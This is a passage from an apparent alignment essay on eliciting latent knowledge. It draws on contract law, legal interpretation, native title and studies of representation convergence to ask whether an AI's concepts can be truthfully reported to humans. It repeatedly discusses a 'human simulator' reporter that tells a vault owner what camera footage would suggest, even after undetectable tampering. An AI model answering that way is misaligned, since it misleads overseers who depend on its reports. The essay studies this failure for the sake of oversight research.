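Shared concepts would not be enough, because people also rely on shared norms when their instructions don't cover a situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour, with a contract between an employer and a worker. A complete contract would specify what each side owes in every possible state of the world. Real contracts specify far less. A farmer who agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 has probably not discussed what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

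Some gaps in a contract exist because nobody thought of the contingency, or because drafting a clause for it would have cost too much. Others concern facts that a court could not observe, or could not verify at reasonable cost, so making payment depend on them would be pointless. The diamond's location after flawless tampering is one such fact. The owner could write a clause about it into the contract with her AI, but she could not enforce it.

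Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate the role of norms with a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When someone later puts a vase of water in its path, the robot knocks the vase over, because it is rewarded only for carrying boxes. A human worker on the same terms would walk around the vase, even if her contract didn't mention it. She treats the contract as if it contained an implied term against breaking things. If she ignored that term, she might have to pay for the vase or lose her job, and she would probably feel ashamed. The employer can anticipate this when he hires her, so he doesn't need to list everything she must not break.

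No simple rule about vases would cover every case. If the boxes contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, the worker should probably let the vase break. That might change if the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that building all of a community's norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They propose a machine that can predict how the community would judge an action in its context, and that counts expected condemnation against the action. People develop this ability early, and children understand that rules can depend on context between the ages of two and three. For a robot to have the ability, somebody must work out how to build it.

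They present this as a conjecture, and they wrote before language models had learned from vast amounts of human text. A current model would probably guess correctly about the vase. The proposal has a different weakness for a system that knows much more than people do, because communities condemn only what they find out about. A machine that learns to avoid whatever people would condemn after watching the camera footage would ignore an undetectable theft, as the human simulator would. To do better, it would need a description of the event in terms that people could judge. The worker, her employer and a court already have that description because they can all see a broken vase.

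### How much do people agree?

People seem to be bad at estimating how far others share their concepts. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, recruited 1,799 people in the United States and assigned each one a target, either an animal or a politician. Someone whose target was the finch saw 36 pairs of other animals, such as a whale and a penguin, and chose the one in each pair that was more like a finch. Every question came up twice, and each time the participant also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree.

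Participants gave the same answer the second time in 88% of cases, so they were not choosing at random. Marti and colleagues put the average agreement between two people at 50%, with a range from 33% to 62% across the words. These figures are hard to interpret because 33% cannot be a plain rate of agreement. If a share *p* of people choose the whale, two random people agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is at least one half.

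Marti and colleagues' main analysis, which is more informative, groups people whose answers follow a similar pattern, allowing for inconsistency in each person's answers. With about 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 groups for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. The sizes of the groups matter more than their number. If half the population belonged to one group, 30% to another and 20% to a third, two random people would be in the same group with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. Marti and colleagues estimated this probability at about 14% to 70% for the animals and 13% to 33% for the politicians. Over most of the range of actual agreement, however, participants expected about two thirds of other people to agree with them.

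In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, and the results showed a similar number of groups. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

Two people can differ on whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still agree on which birds are finches. But a judge who extends a precedent also relies on a sense of which things are alike, and the experiment suggests that people may differ considerably on this even when they agree on the plain cases. The participants were fairly homogeneous, so a more diverse group might have differed more.

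Judges often use a dictionary to find a word's ordinary meaning, and some now search a corpus, a large collection of texts, to see how people use the word. *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (Tobia, 2020) compared the results of both methods with people's own judgments. Neither method reliably matched those judgments, and the two methods' results differed sharply. Dictionary definitions tended to be broad and led readers to include more things, while data on common usage pointed them to typical examples. Tobia also warns that a use missing from the corpus may still fall within a word's ordinary meaning. Few writers may ever have called a canoe a vehicle, but people might still say it is one if asked.

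An early version of this work, from 2018, reported eight studies with 1,327 participants, including 230 law students and 98 US judges. One of the words tested was "vehicle". People applied their own concept of a vehicle differently from a dictionary definition or usage data, and the results were very similar for lawyers and non-lawyers. This is mildly reassuring, because judges seem to understand ordinary words much as other people do, even if the dictionaries and usage data they cite as proof of a word's meaning are unreliable.

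Lawyers may still disagree about which words in a law are likely to be hard to interpret. In *The challenge of open-texture in law* (2024), Guitton, Tamo-Larrieux and colleagues asked pairs of annotators to mark the open-textured words in legal texts, including the EU's data protection regulation. The term covered ambiguous and vague words as well as value-laden ones like "justice". In the main part of the study, twenty law students first worked alone and then reviewed their partners' lists.

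Guitton and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. If two students agree on 90% of words and chance alone would give 80%, kappa is (0.9 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5. Average kappa was 0.24 when the students worked alone and 0.70 after they had seen each other's lists. Before that review, the pairs had agreed on only 106 different words out of the 761 that anyone had flagged.

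Some students may have just gone along with their partners. Guitton and colleagues doubt this, because the students' reasons for flagging words had much the same distribution in both rounds. That is weak evidence, since a student who deferred to a partner about a word could also have deferred about the reason. But if most of the increase was genuine, some of the agreement that courts depend on comes from lawyers talking to each other, as judges do in hearings and with colleagues. A reporter could join such discussions only if it could already explain itself in human terms.

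### Two laws for the same land

The people in these studies at least shared most of the surroundings they took for granted. Australian courts faced a much wider gap when Aboriginal people claimed land under their own law. According to the prevailing reasoning, every right in land after a colony's founding came from a Crown grant. Under this reasoning, a people who held land communally under their own law had no title to it.

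The Aboriginal claimants in *Milirrpum v Nabalco* lost in 1971. In 1985 Justice Deane of the High Court still described the generally accepted view as being that the common law was "ignorant of any communal native title", words that the Aboriginal lawyer Noel Pearson quotes in his *Speech to the American Bar Association*. The High Court recognized native title in *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)* in 1992, after Australia had refused to do so for 204 years by Pearson's count. Other courts in the same legal tradition had recognized it in the United States in 1823 and in New Zealand in 1847, so the concept was available to any Australian judge willing to use it.

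The High Court recognized native title without adopting Aboriginal law. In *The Concept of Native Title at Common Law* (1997), Pearson starts from the court's statement that native title is not a common law title, but a title that the common law recognizes. He adds that it isn't an Aboriginal law title either, because Aboriginal law plainly recognizes title in places where the common law will not. He calls native title a "recognition concept" and places it in a "recognition space" between the two systems. Native title therefore includes only those rights in land under Aboriginal law that the common law is prepared to recognize.

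Set notation helps show what the translation lost, but it makes this look tidier than it was because it assumes that somebody can list both sets in one vocabulary. Until 1992 the courts treated the overlap as empty, so the claimants lost everything. After 1992 they lost whatever lay outside the overlap, and the common law determined its boundary. Chesterman, in *'Skeletal Legal Principles'*, quotes the High Court's limit in *Mabo*, which rules out recognition that would "fracture a skeletal principle of our legal system". The court reordered property rights but left British sovereignty alone. Chesterman describes the result as a form of title inferior to the most common forms of tenure.

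Even the contents of the overlap remained in dispute. Pearson argued in his *Sir Ninian Stephen Annual Lecture 2003* that the High Court had misinterpreted the statutory definition of native title in two later cases. He also disagreed with recent decisions of the court in *Land Is Susceptible of Ownership*, published the same year, where he argued that Indigenous people who occupy land are entitled to possession of it if the Crown has not expropriated their title. Lavery (2022) counts about 450 positive determinations of native title nearly thirty years after *Mabo*, with hundreds of claims still unresolved.

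The claimants could seek a correction only from the legal system that had made the mistake. They had to argue in its courts and in its vocabulary, and no Aboriginal court could overrule the High Court. A strong line of earlier decisions stood against the claim in *Mabo*, and the High Court could recognize native title only by refusing to follow it. When judges lack the right concept at the start, following precedent can preserve the error for generations.

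The judge and the claimant in this dispute were both human beings, with the same kind of body, and both had learned to speak as children from the people around them. They could stand on the same riverbank and point at the same water. Aboriginal people could also learn the common law well enough to show judges what they had missed. Pearson does this in the court's own terms when he accuses it of abandoning "the time-honoured methodology of the common law".

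The SmartVault's owner is in some ways in the claimants' position, because an answer can use her concepts only as far as the AI's ontology can represent them. She is worse off in one respect, because she gets a yes or a no in her own words and may have no reason to suspect that anything is missing. The claimants could tell that the court's answer left something out, because they knew what their own law gave them.

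## How far do an AI's concepts differ from ours?

The further the AI's ontology is from the owner's, the more a plain yes or no leaves out. Christiano and colleagues describe three ways the two ontologies might fail to match.

The AI might represent the world in more fundamental physical terms than people do. People think of a vault as a set of solid bodies, while the AI might represent it as atoms, or as something smaller that physicists have not discovered yet. Or the AI might work at a higher level, forecasting politics decades ahead from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual voter wants. Or its representations might be neither finer nor coarser than ours, and a person inspecting them might not recognize them as abstractions.

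Christiano and colleagues find the deeper-physics case useful to picture but don't think it very likely. They worry by far the most about messy mismatches. As evidence, they pointed in 2021 to large language models, in which people could recognize some structures and computations but not many others. They thought these models might mostly use human concepts that researchers hadn't found yet, but also that models might become harder to understand as they reached and passed human ability. Their fully worked example is about physics because a clean example of a messy mismatch is hard to give.

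### Gliders

The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, and all other cells die or stay dead. Some patterns of cells behave like objects. One example is the glider, a pattern of five live cells that returns to its original shape every four steps, shifted one cell diagonally.

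Christiano and colleagues imagine people who live in this world but cannot see the cells. For each block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, they see only how many are alive. If a count of five travels steadily across the blocks, they infer an object, which they call a D. They know that Ds move diagonally and that turbulent regions occasionally emit one. The predictor works with the cells. It starts from every possible history of the grid, discards those that conflict with the observed counts, and forecasts from the rest.

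Someone then asks whether there is a D at a certain place and time. The direct translator looks up the cell pattern for a D and adds up the probabilities of all histories with that pattern at that place and time. The human simulator works out the counts people would see, infers which objects they would believe in, and answers from those beliefs.

Training for the simplest reporter could produce the direct translator if the objects are small, because the direct translator needs only a dictionary, while the human simulator needs the entire human picture of the world. Suppose there are five kinds of object, each fitting in a square of 3 by 3 cells, and the human simulator takes 6,000 bits for the rules about how objects behave and a method for inferring them from counts. A dictionary that records each cell as alive or dead takes only 5 × 9 = 45 bits. If every object instead fills a square of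 100 by 100 cells, the dictionary grows to 5 × 10,000 = 50,000 bits. The human simulator hardly grows, because a rule such as "moves diagonally at a fixed speed" is no longer for a large object than for a small one.

(These numbers are invented. Christiano and colleagues claim only that the dictionary grows in proportion to the number of cells, and that the human rules grow more slowly.)

Favouring the fastest reporter can fail for the same reason. The human simulator can be faster than the direct translator, because it can work from coarse counts while the direct translator has to check every cell of a pattern.

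The argument assumes that the dictionary has to list the cells one by one. A regular pattern has a much shorter description, and one could also describe a D by its behaviour and let the reporter search for the pattern that fits, though the search might take a long time. Christiano and colleagues also concede that a similar example, with layers of physics, isn't particularly realistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity. So the Game of Life shows that simplicity is an unreliable way to select the direct translator, even when the translation is definite, but it doesn't show that the human simulator will usually be simpler.

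### When does a translation have to exist?

Christiano and colleagues assume that straightforward questions about the physical world have a correct translation into the AI's ontology, however strange that ontology is. If string theory is true, tables and diamonds are made of strings, but they still exist. An AI clever enough to discover such physics could probably still identify the tables, just as quantum physicists can still talk about billiard balls. However, training may not reward the AI for doing so.

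A translation exists if no single state of the predictor is compatible with both yes and no. The Game of Life meets this condition because the cells determine which objects there are. A higher-level model may not meet it. Suppose an AI forecasts a city's traffic from a few totals and represents no individual drivers. The totals are the same whether Anna drove to work or stayed at home, so the AI's state doesn't determine which she did. Christiano and colleagues expect that an AI with high-level principles could still predict individual people well, but it would need further inference to do so, and a reporter could not simply look up the answer.

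Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a translation is certain to exist even if nobody knows what the other ontology is like. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains these parts with a latent variable, meaning a quantity in the model that nobody observes directly. Alice's latent variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

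1. Mediation: for someone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
2. Redundancy: either part is enough by itself to work out Λ. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Suppose someone flips a coin with an unknown bias 1,000 times. Let X₁ be the first 500 flips, X₂ the last 500, and Λ the probability of heads. If Alice knows that Λ is 0.6, she learns nothing more about the last 500 flips by seeing the first 500, so mediation holds. Redundancy holds approximately, because one can estimate Λ from the share of heads in either half to within about √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 0.02.

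Bob may explain the flips differently, perhaps by the coin's shape and the way someone tosses it. Wentworth and Lorell prove that his latent variable must still determine Alice's, provided that it also makes the two halves independent. If Bob's variable didn't determine the bias, someone who knew his variable could still learn about the bias from the first half and use that to predict the second half better. But then the halves wouldn't be independent given Bob's variable.

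They also prove the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use a complete record of either the first 500 flips or the last 500 as his latent variable. So if Alice wants to be sure that her concept can be recovered from whatever Bob uses, it must be recoverable from either half alone.

A fact that leaves a trace in only one place fails this test. The 17th flip came up either heads or tails, but Bob can't tell which from the last 500 flips, and he can predict those flips just as well without representing the 17th. Similarly, if a thief left only a scratch on one door, another ontology may have nothing that corresponds to "the door he used".

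Concepts translate better when they show up in many places. One of Wentworth and Lorell's examples is the temperature of a gas, which can be worked out from any sizeable chunk of the gas. Another, an example of redundancy only, is the colour of a bicycle, which is visible in almost any small patch of a photograph of it. This may explain why so many ordinary words translate easily, but it doesn't remove open texture. Each half of a photograph may clearly show a toy car without settling whether the park rule covers it.

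For ELK, the theorem has two serious limits. First, Alice and Bob have to make the same predictions about the two parts, whereas the SmartVault's predictor is useful because it foresees what people cannot. Second, when the conditions hold only approximately, the guarantee limits the error only on average. Suppose that on one night in a thousand a thief takes the diamond and fools both of the vault's cameras perfectly. If a fair coin toss counts as one bit of uncertainty, each camera's footage leaves this much uncertainty about whether the diamond is there:

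0.001 × log₂(1/0.001) + 0.999 × log₂(1/0.999) ≈ 0.011 bits.

That is a very small error. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's coin-flip examples, redundancy fails by 0.058 bits. But an AI that had no variable for theft and always assumed the diamond was in place would also be within the limit. It would be right on 999 nights and wrong on the night of the theft.

Wentworth and Lorell add that even where natural latents exist, the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents. An owner could therefore know from the theorem that a translation between her concepts and the system's exists, without knowing how to translate any particular word.

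### A formula in place of a judge

Peter de Blanc proposed a way to compute the entries. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent that has adopted a better model of the world but whose goal is still stated in terms of the old one. He calls this an ontological crisis. For example, an agent's goal might be to keep a room at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent's new physics contains no atoms, that definition no longer refers to anything.

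In his set-up, a model consists of hidden states, the probabilities with which each action moves the agent between them, and the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The method looks for a map φ from new states to old ones, and a second map back. For each action it does roughly the following:

1. It translates a new state into the old model.
2. It predicts the effect of the action there.
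3. It translates the result back into the new model.
4. It compares this with what the new model predicts directly.

It runs the same test in the other direction and also compares the sensor readings. It measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and looks for the two maps that give the smallest total. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states that φ maps it to.

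His example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. In the best of ten runs, the method mapped each end to the corresponding end, and mapped the new middle place to the old second and third places with probabilities 0.503 and 0.496. The right-hand end therefore keeps its value of 1 and the other places stay at 0, as one would hope.

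The result would look odder if the agent had wanted to stand in the third place from the left. The same map would give the new fourth place a value of 1 and the middle place 0.496. A judge deciding whether the middle place counts would ask why anyone wanted the agent in the third place. If it was to switch on a lamp, the answer would depend on where the lamp is. De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, so such a purpose can affect the answer only if the model already includes it. The middle place gets about half the value of the fourth without anyone having considered the case, so whoever chose the formula in effect decided it in advance, like Hart's drafter.

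The formula also cannot distinguish two old states that produce the same sensor readings and respond the same way to every action. If one contains a real diamond and the other a perfect fake, swapping them leaves the total unchanged, although the owner cares only about the real one.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it isn't computationally tractable for large ontologies. He rejects the easier option of defining the goal entirely in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes, because they are only a proxy for what people want and an agent might manipulate them. The human simulator has the same problem, since it answers from the footage even when someone has faked it.

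### Do different models end up with the same concepts?

Large translations between an AI's concepts and ours might be unnecessary if capable systems tend to arrive at similar concepts. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even when one learns from images and another from text. A representation is the list of numbers that a network computes for an input. The hypothesis is about agreement between models, so it would help with ELK only if the models also converged on something like human concepts.

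The best-known test uses 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, a vision model picks out the 10 other images whose representations are most similar to its own. A language model does the same for the caption. The score is the share of the 10 neighbours that the two models have in common, averaged over all pairs. If each model picked its neighbours at random, the score would be about 0.01 (10/1,023).

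*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of how far one vision model and one language model agreed on which samples were nearest neighbours. When the models chose from 1,024 samples, they agreed on only about 1.35 neighbours out of 10, a score of 0.135, though this is far above chance. When they chose from 15 million, the score fell to 0.008. With so few samples, two models may settle on the same fairly poor neighbour because nothing closer is available. With more samples, a vision model might match a car with another car in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car, and both choices would be sensible.

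Researchers disagree about what the fall in the score means. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the 10 nearest neighbours among millions are much closer to the original than the 10 nearest among a thousand, so the larger test measures finer similarity. They attribute the fall at least partly to this. Both they and Koepke and colleagues found that agreement stays roughly stable if the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the number of samples. Both teams therefore seem to agree that image and text models share coarse categories. Within those categories, Koepke and colleagues found that neither stronger language models nor richer captions produced agreement. Coarse agreement would be enough for most plain cases, but not for cases in the penumbra.

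Another dispute concerns whether models become more alike as they improve. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise with the size of a network even when two representations have nothing to do with each other. Wider networks produce more accidental similarity. Deeper ones offer more layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs many times, so that captions no longer belonged to their images, and recomputed the score each time. They took a threshold τ that shuffled pairs rarely exceed and converted the raw score *s* to

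(*s* − τ) / (1 − τ),

or to zero if *s* was below the threshold. If the raw score is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.30, for example, the corrected score is 0.10/0.70 ≈ 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One of their measures, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the overall pattern of similarities among all the inputs. The correlation between CKA scores and the language model's capability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. The correlation for a measure based on shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are becoming more alike in which things they represent as near each other, but not in how far apart they represent them.

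Shi and colleagues question the first half of the correction's result, arguing that the upward trend in CKA may disappear because of how the correction treats the best-matching layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, corrected CKA still trended upward. They regard convergence of the overall structure as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) had offered evidence for it from minimum spanning trees, the shortest networks of links that connect all the inputs. But on the image and text models that Shi and colleagues studied, about 88% of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the local one.

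*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but says there is no consensus on what the representations converge to. Some of the similarity may have little to do with learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters using CKA, a measure of similarity. Trained models scored 0.612 and untrained models with random parameters scored 0.864, so training had made the models less alike. The remaining similarity was mostly in how the models processed their input, and the paper attributes it to shared architecture and shared statistics of language. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects more generally that similarity between two sets of numbers may be a spurious correlation, and suggests looking at how a system uses its representations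 in a task.

That seems the right test for ELK too. Two models might arrange photographs of diamonds similarly, but this would not show that either has a variable for a particular diamond's location, or uses one to make predictions.

### Robins and penguins

Comparisons with human concepts are more directly useful, and the main ones involve language models. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,049 items in 34 categories from 1970s psychology experiments in which people rated how good an example each item was of its category. "Orange", for instance, is a more typical fruit than "squash".

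Shani and colleagues first tested more than 40 language models to see whether they would sort the items as people do. They took each model's representations of the words, used a standard algorithm to group them into as many clusters as there were human categories, and compared the clusters with the categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, an older model with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and equalled or beat models a hundred times larger.

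The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close the representation of each item (such as "robin") was to that of its category name ("bird"), and compared this with the human ratings. Most correlations were below 0.2. BERT reached 0.38, but most text-generating models were below 0.15. The layers that separated the categories best were systematically worse at typicality.

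If this carries over to the words in statutes, it matters for hard cases, because Hart's judge needs a sense of what is typical when she compares a new object with the standard instance. A system could put cars and bicycles in the right groups and still judge a toy car to be more or less like a standard car than she does.

These results should be read with caution, because distance between two representations is only one way to measure typicality in a model. A current chatbot asked whether a robin or a penguin is the more typical bird would very probably choose the robin, but we could not tell from that answer whether the model represents birds as people do or has learned what people say about them. People also vary in which things they find alike, as the finch experiment showed, so even a perfect model could not match everyone. Shani and colleagues needed access to the models' internal representations,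 so they tested no closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude.

Shani and colleagues also report that the models' clusters balance brevity and preserved detail better than human categories do. This is less surprising given that the clustering algorithm is designed to minimize the spread within clusters, which is one of the two components of their score. Human categories also serve other purposes, and Shani and colleagues suggest that the categories' apparent inefficiency helps people reason flexibly.

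### What AlphaZero taught the grandmasters

All of these language models learned from text that people wrote, and the photographs and captions in the other experiments also came from people. We would expect such training to produce broad agreement with human categories, so this agreement is little evidence about a system that learns mainly from sensors or from its own experiments. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that convergence remains largely unexplored for models that predict the effects of actions. The SmartVault's predictor is such a model.

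The chess program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without human examples. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the representations that emerged during its training, although nobody had programmed those concepts in. The rules of chess apparently make some ideas useful to any strong player, which gives some support to the view that minds in the same environment will share concepts.

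AlphaZero also had concepts that people lacked. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted some of these and taught them to four grandmasters. They had described the method in a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They treated a concept as a direction in the space of the network's internal activity and looked for directions that explained why AlphaZero preferred one sequence of moves to another. They kept a concept only if another AI could learn it and play better as a result, and if it contained something absent from the representations of human games.

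The grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated each concept, together with AlphaZero's moves. In one position, most players would capture with a rook on the kingside, while AlphaZero moved its queen back to regroup on the queenside. Afterwards, all four grandmasters found AlphaZero's choice more often than before. Many of the new concepts combined familiar chess ideas in ways that broke with traditional principles.

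This shows that people can learn some machine concepts that are new to them. It is weaker evidence of how many they can learn, since the method found only concepts that correspond to a single direction, and the filter removed those that another AI could not learn. The pupils were also among the best players in the world. They showed their understanding by choosing moves, whereas a reporter has to answer in words the owner already uses. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that communicating such concepts may require new language, and they avoided the problem by relying on the grandmasters' ability to generalize from examples.

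For systems well beyond today's, the arguments are mostly conjectures. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited capacity to pass information around will tend to represent natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that connects two parts of the world. That would favour shared concepts at any level of ability. Christiano and colleagues worry, by contrast, that models will become less comprehensible as they improve. AlphaZero fits both views to some extent, since it rediscovered human concepts and then went beyond them.

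Chess is also an unusually favourable case for translating an AI's concepts into ours. AlphaZero and the grandmasters share a complete description of every position, and a grandmaster who doubts one of its moves can play the game out to see who wins. The SmartVault's owner cannot check an answer about the diamond in that way.

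## Can past rulings teach an AI to decide new cases?

The owner can at least give the AI the answers she could check, as a court gives a new judge its precedents, and hope that it extends them correctly to new cases. In the scooter case, two patterns fitted the same past decisions, but usually far more rules fit.

### Four thousand rules for one park

Suppose a court describes each object brought to a park by five yes-or-no features: whether it has wheels, has an engine, carries a person, goes faster than walking pace and travels on land. This gives 2⁵ = 32 kinds of object. A complete rule sorts each kind into "vehicle" or "not a vehicle", so there are 2³² possible rules, or more than four billion. If the court has ruled on 20 kinds, 12 remain open, and 2¹² = 4,096 rules are consistent with every past decision.

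For each open kind, exactly half of those 4,096 rules classify it as a vehicle, so the 20 rulings alone give no guidance on it. A ruling on one open kind would eliminate half of the rules, but the rest would still split evenly on each of the other 11.

Judges can decide new cases because they don't take most of the 4,096 rules seriously. One of these rules might ban everything with an engine except slow things that carry nobody and have no wheels, and no council would have a reason to adopt it. A neural network's design and training also make it more likely to learn some rules than others. If its biases match people's closely enough, it will extend the rulings as they would, but the rulings cannot guarantee that match.

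Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, is more optimistic about precedent. On his reading of Hart, decisions accumulate around a disputed phrase, and later judges can work out its meaning by triangulating among them. This is plausible for a new object somewhere between a moped and a pram, but less so for one well outside the area the precedents cover. Caputo also proposes having a language model generate cases to illustrate a principle. He has a related worry that the model may mostly produce cases near the core meaning of a word, which are the ones people need least.

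He also draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of incompletely theorized agreements, in which people agree on how to decide a case without agreeing why. One judge may keep mopeds out of the park because they are noisy and another because they are dangerous, and they can sit on the same court for years without settling which reason is right. Such agreements are useful in a society whose members have different values, but less useful to somebody who has to learn from the court's results alone. The two judges will disagree when a case involves a silent electric moped, and their past joint decisions do not show which of them to follow.

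### The scorer and the score sheet

A learner can also go wrong by predicting the judge rather than learning the rule. Hart's *The Concept of Law* illustrates the difference with a simple game whose players keep score themselves by applying a scoring rule, say one point for each ball that lands over a line. If they appoint a scorer to settle disputes, his decisions become final, but the rule stays the same and he has a duty to apply it as well as he can. A player who insists that the ball was over the line is making a claim about where it landed, so he can be right even when the scorer rules against him.

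Hart contrasts law with scorer's discretion, a game in which the scorer cannot make a mistake because the score is whatever he says. A supreme court can make mistakes, even though its decisions are final. An ordinary game can also survive some bad decisions by its scorer. But if he ignored the scoring rule most of the time, the players would either stop accepting his decisions or be playing scorer's discretion instead.

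Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge in Massachusetts, had taken a different view in his 1897 lecture *The Path of the Law*, describing law as a prediction of what the courts will in fact do. This description suits a lawyer whose client wants to know whether he will have to pay. The usual objection, which Hart also makes, is that it doesn't suit the judge, who can't decide whether a scooter is a vehicle by predicting her own decision. If she consults the rule and the precedents, she is treating them as reasons for her decision rather than as evidence of what she will decide.

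Hart and Holmes were not writing about machines, so applying their ideas to a reporter goes beyond what they claimed. A comparable case would be someone who learns the ordinary game only from the score sheet and a recording of each ball. He could learn either to judge whether balls land over the line or to predict the scorer. If the scorer makes no mistakes during the lessons, both methods match the sheet perfectly. But if a post blocks the scorer's view of one corner and he never awards points there, predicting the scorer matches the sheet better.

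The human simulator uses the second method: it predicts how a person would answer, much as Holmes described lawyers predicting what courts will do. This is the right method for some questions. If somebody asks whether the owner would approve of moving the diamond to a different pedestal, the correct answer depends on her reaction. But her reaction doesn't determine whether the diamond is in the vault.

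### Old errors and new ones

Machine learning has a standard result about how far success on old cases carries over to new ones. In *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010), Shai Ben-David and colleagues consider a classifier, a function that sorts cases into yes and no, which learns from one population of cases and then has to deal with another. Leaving aside the extra uncertainty from small samples, their bound is

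*ε*_new(*h*) ≤ *ε*_old(*h*) + *d* + λ.

Here *ε*_new(*h*) and *ε*_old(*h*) are the shares of new and old cases that the classifier *h* gets wrong. The term *d* measures how different the two populations are. It is the largest gap, across all pairs of classifiers the system could learn, between how often the two classifiers disagree on old cases and how often they disagree on new ones. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of old-case error and new-case error that any single classifier of this kind can achieve.

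Suppose a system gets 1% of the old cases wrong, *d* is 0.20, and the best single classifier gets 5% of the old cases and 10% of the new ones wrong, so that λ is 0.15. The argument takes three steps:

1. On old cases, the system and the best classifier can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06 of them.
2. On new cases they can disagree more often, but by no more than *d*, so on at most 0.06 + 0.20 = 0.26.
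3. The system can be wrong on a new case only if it disagrees with the best classifier or the best classifier is wrong too. Its error is therefore at most 0.26 + 0.10 = 0.36.

The upper bound on the error rate for new cases is 0.01 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.36. A system with a 1% error rate on the cases people checked could therefore be wrong on up to 36% of the new ones, though the actual error may be much lower.

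Unfaithful reporters and unsettled words affect different terms of the formula. Everything that makes ELK difficult is in *d*, as flawless tampering shows. The direct translator is right about the diamond in both populations, so λ is zero if the system could in principle learn that reporter. The human simulator also makes no errors on the old cases, so the two reporters agree there. But they always disagree about flawless tampering, so *d* is at least the share of new cases that involve it. If that share is 90%, the bound permits an error of 90% or more, and the human simulator would in fact be wrong that often.

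Suppose that 30 of every 100 new cases involve a diamond wedged in a crack, and that nobody has decided whether the crack is part of the vault. A reporter that handles the other 70 correctly and treats the crack as inside has an error of zero if the owner later agrees and 0.30 if she doesn't. Until she decides, its error and λ are both undefined, because both count mistakes and these 30 cases have no right answer yet. If several owners ruled half of the cracks inside and half outside, and no reporter could tell the two groups apart, every reporter would get 15 of the 30 wrong, and λ would be at least 0.15 however much training data anyone collected.

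A follower of Dworkin, or an epistemicist, would reply that λ has always had a value, but nobody can use an unknown value to decide whether to trust a reporter.

### What training on correct answers can guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved results specifically about reporters in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They model the situation as a causal influence diagram, a network of random variables that includes the AI's answer and its reward. The developers can observe only some of the variables, so the reward cannot depend directly on the others. An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of the variable in question, and honest if it gives the value the AI considers most probable.

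An honest answer can differ from the true one. If a linesman is right 99% of the time, a football referee who relies on him will occasionally make an honest call that is wrong. But Friedl and colleagues show that honest and true answers are the same for a sufficiently capable AI whose observations are enough to identify the right answer. Such an AI's best guesses are always correct, so developers who reward true answers also reward honest ones.

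The problem comes from whoever gives the rewards. In one example, a human engineer labels code as correct or incorrect, and the developers want the AI to then judge code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to find. Two theorems cover cases like this.

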